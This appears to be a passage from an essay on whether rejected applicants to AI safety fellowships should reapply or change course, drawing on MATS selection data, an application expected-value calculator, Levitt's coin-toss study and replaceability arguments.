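Some programs put useful information in their rejection letters. According to *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, Lateral Workshop tells its best rejected applicants that they came close, and SPAR has a separate letter for the top 10%. One person who reached the third stage at MATS received long comments on their work test, although a language model had generated much of them. A general invitation to reapply is uninformative because nearly everyone gets one.

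The independent researcher rmoehn wished that in early 2016 he had found a patient mentor who would have noticed his weak background in machine learning. Instead, he spent up to a week on each application, which took time away from his research. Good feedback might have led him to prepare differently, though not necessarily to leave sooner.

### Whether chances stay the same

The example assumes that applicants never improve. If that were true and everyone reapplied, people who had been rejected once would have a 5.9% chance, slightly lower than newcomers' 6.5%. At MATS, returning applicants did much better than newcomers. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, part of the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection, reports that 26% of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Only ranked applicants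 could get an offer, and not all of them were guaranteed one.

The early stages account for only part of the difference between returning applicants and first-timers. On the empirical track, about 49% of returning applicants and 31% of first-timers reached the final stage. Mentors then ranked 25.9% of the returning finalists and 14.6% of the first-time finalists.

Either practice or self-selection could explain this. In the worked example, 200 strong and 735 weak applicants remain out of every 1,000 after the first round. If all the strong ones reapply but only a fifth of the weak ones do, returning applicants have a 12.4% chance, almost double the newcomers' rate, even though nobody has improved. This could happen if people who got far the first time were more likely to try again. MATS asked applicants only whether they had applied before, not when or how far they got, so its data can't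 separate the two explanations. A rejected applicant therefore can't assume that reapplying would give them a 15.2% chance of being ranked.

But even modest improvement would change the decision. If the work someone does between rounds gives a weak applicant a 5% chance of becoming a strong one, that fully offsets the drop in their estimated odds from the first rejection. With a 10% chance, the applicant's odds rise from 6.5% to 7.3% despite the rejection, and continuing makes sense. Someone who has since published a project or found a mentor has a better reason to reapply than someone who submits the same application.

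### A calculator for a single application

*Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, a post by the organizers of such a fellowship, offers a calculator for deciding whether to apply:

expected value = chance of acceptance × (stipend + other benefits − value of the alternative) + value of information − cost of applying

Other benefits include contacts, career prospects and any good the person expects to do. The organizers set the value of information (what the applicant learns from applying) at £10. The table shows the results for their two fictional examples, an undergraduate who needs four hours to apply and a professional who needs three.

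| | Undergraduate | Professional, normal place | Professional, senior place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceptance | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Stipend | £7,500 | £7,500 | £9,500 |
| Other benefits | £8,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Income given up | £3,000 | £16,000 | £16,000 |
| Cost of applying | £80 | £180 | £180 |
| Expected value | +£180 | −£20 | +£180 |

The undergraduate should apply despite having one-fifth of the professional's chance of acceptance. Whether the professional should apply depends almost entirely on the guess of £10,000 for other benefits. If the true figure were £6,000, taking either kind of place would leave the professional worse off, so a better chance of acceptance wouldn't help.

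An applicant who commented on the same post objected that chances are probably very uneven, with a few applicants likely to get in and most having almost no chance, as in the worked example. The applicant added that people who already apply wherever they can take the time from another application rather than from an evening off, and that programs with better odds are more likely to give them an interview they can learn from. The applicant also said that repeated rejection is discouraging. The organizer replied that people could account for this by valuing their time more highly, perhaps at £200 an hour if they hate applying. At that rate, the undergraduate's expected value falls to −£540. The organizer also thought it more important to estimate correctly what the person would do during the fellowship, which takes over a hundred times as long as the application.

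The organizers want people to apply, and their estimate of two to four hours covers only their own program. The applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS spent about 60 hours across seven programs. At 22 hours and £20 an hour, the undergraduate's expected value would be −£180. But when a program selects in stages, applicants spend most of those hours only if they are doing well. In the summer of 2026, 5.7% of all MATS applicants got offers, compared with 16% of those who applied to mentors and 24% of those invited to a test or an interview. An applicant can submit the short first form and decide about the rest later.

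The same applicant's results also show that one rejection may mean little. MATS turned them down after a work test, but they got offers from three of the other programs, including one that reportedly accepts about 1% of applicants.

The calculator treats each application separately. Someone who enters a 3.5% chance every time will get the same answer after the tenth rejection as before the first. To use it repeatedly, they would have to lower the chance after each rejection and raise it when they have evidence of improvement.

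### Whether people stay too long

People may find it hard to leave even when the odds favor leaving. In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) tested whether undecided people are too reluctant to make major changes. His website invited people struggling with a decision to toss a virtual coin. Heads meant making the change, and tails meant keeping things as they were for at least two months. The study collected 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job.

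For important decisions, people who got heads were 11 percentage points more likely than people who got tails to report six months later that they had made the change. Levitt took the difference in average happiness between everyone who got heads and everyone who got tails, and divided it by those 11 points. He estimated that making a change raised happiness by about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale. He found no clear effect at two months.

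The result for jobs is much less certain. Getting heads raised the share of people who quit by only 7 percentage points. The estimated effect of quitting was a 5.2-point increase in happiness, with a 95% range of about 0.7 to 9.7. The method arrives at this estimate by taking the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups, which was less than 0.4 points, and multiplying it by 14. The estimated effect of going back to school was zero, also with a wide margin of error, so the study does not show that every major change makes people happier.

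The participants were unusual too. Most had heard of the study through Levitt's *Freakonomics* podcast and blog or related media. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they were willing to let a coin influence a serious decision. Many never completed the later surveys, although reports from friends showed no sign that this biased the main result. Levitt's method measures the effect only on people whose decision the coin could change, so it provides little evidence about someone with a clear reason to stay.

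In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt recommends that anyone who cannot decide should "choose the action that represents a change". This advice is hard to apply to research careers because more than one option can be a change. An engineer who applies to fellowships every year could make a change by giving up the applications or by leaving the engineering job to prepare full time. The study is a reason to take leaving seriously when the arguments seem evenly balanced, but it can't show which change to make.

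### The next-best candidate

People who enter AI safety to do good should also consider who would get the post if they didn't take it. Suppose a researcher would do work worth 100 in a post, and the runner-up, who would otherwise leave the field, would do work worth 90. By taking the post, the researcher adds only 10. If they could instead do work worth 40 in a management job that would otherwise stay empty, the field would gain 30 if they switched.

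Replaceability matters most where other good candidates are waiting, as with the 63 people on MATS's waiting list in the summer of 2026. If an employer would otherwise leave the post empty, the researcher adds the full value of their work. An exceptional researcher can also add much more than a replacement would, while an applicant who only just gets in is probably easier to replace.

The calculator's organizers suggest that altruistic benefits could be worth tens of thousands of pounds to someone who considers AI safety the most pressing problem. The applicant should count only the benefits that would not happen without them. If £6,000 of the professional's £10,000 in other benefits were altruistic, and the next-best candidate would achieve 90% as much, only £600 of that £6,000 would count. Even the senior place would then be worth less to them than their current job.

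Leaving research doesn't have to mean leaving AI safety, since employers struggle to find research managers, chiefs of staff and people with policy experience. For example, rmoehn appears to have a new role at Ashgro, where his experience in software and management may be more useful than it was in research. But these jobs also have a next-best candidate, so a researcher who would be an average operations manager does not help much by competing with a better one.

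### Persistence and rules for stopping

There are good reasons to persist. People who narrowly miss a grant are often about as able as those who narrowly win one, and a growing field may have more places next year. Even a small chance justifies several attempts if the prize is large, as it could be for someone who would do exceptional work. When people stop early, capable ones may give up because of bad luck, as a third of the strong applicants do in the worked example.

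But people can keep trying without doing so full-time. A commenter on rmoehn's account concluded around 2004 or 2005 that he wasn't suited to alignment research. He started a PhD, left it, became a software engineer, and returned to the field in 2017 as an unpaid researcher in his spare time. Another commenter suggested working as a machine learning engineer elsewhere for a year or two before applying to safety teams, and rmoehn agreed that this would have made sense for him. People who do this earn a salary and gain skills while they wait, so they give up less for each later attempt and may be more likely to succeed.

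It helps to set limits before starting, because a recent rejection or the years already spent can distort the decision later. Someone with savings might decide to prepare full time until the end of next year, spend no more than $20,000 including lost pay, and apply to no more than five programs. They should also write down what evidence would justify going beyond those limits. Good evidence, unlike another encouraging form letter, would include an offer of paid work, a mentor's statement that they would hire the person if they had a post, or reaching the final stage of a selective program after failing early the year before.

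The budget should include the salary a person could earn elsewhere, not just what they spend. For a computing PhD who could get a typical industry job, a year as a postdoc means giving up about $110,000 in pay, so the time to decide is before accepting another contract. A student with low expenses can set a later date. If circumstances change, such as when a major funder closes or a new program opens, the person can revise the limits, but they should be able to name the new fact that prompted the revision. If the evidence hasn't appeared by the date they set, they can take the other job and still apply once a year, if applying takes only a few evenings.
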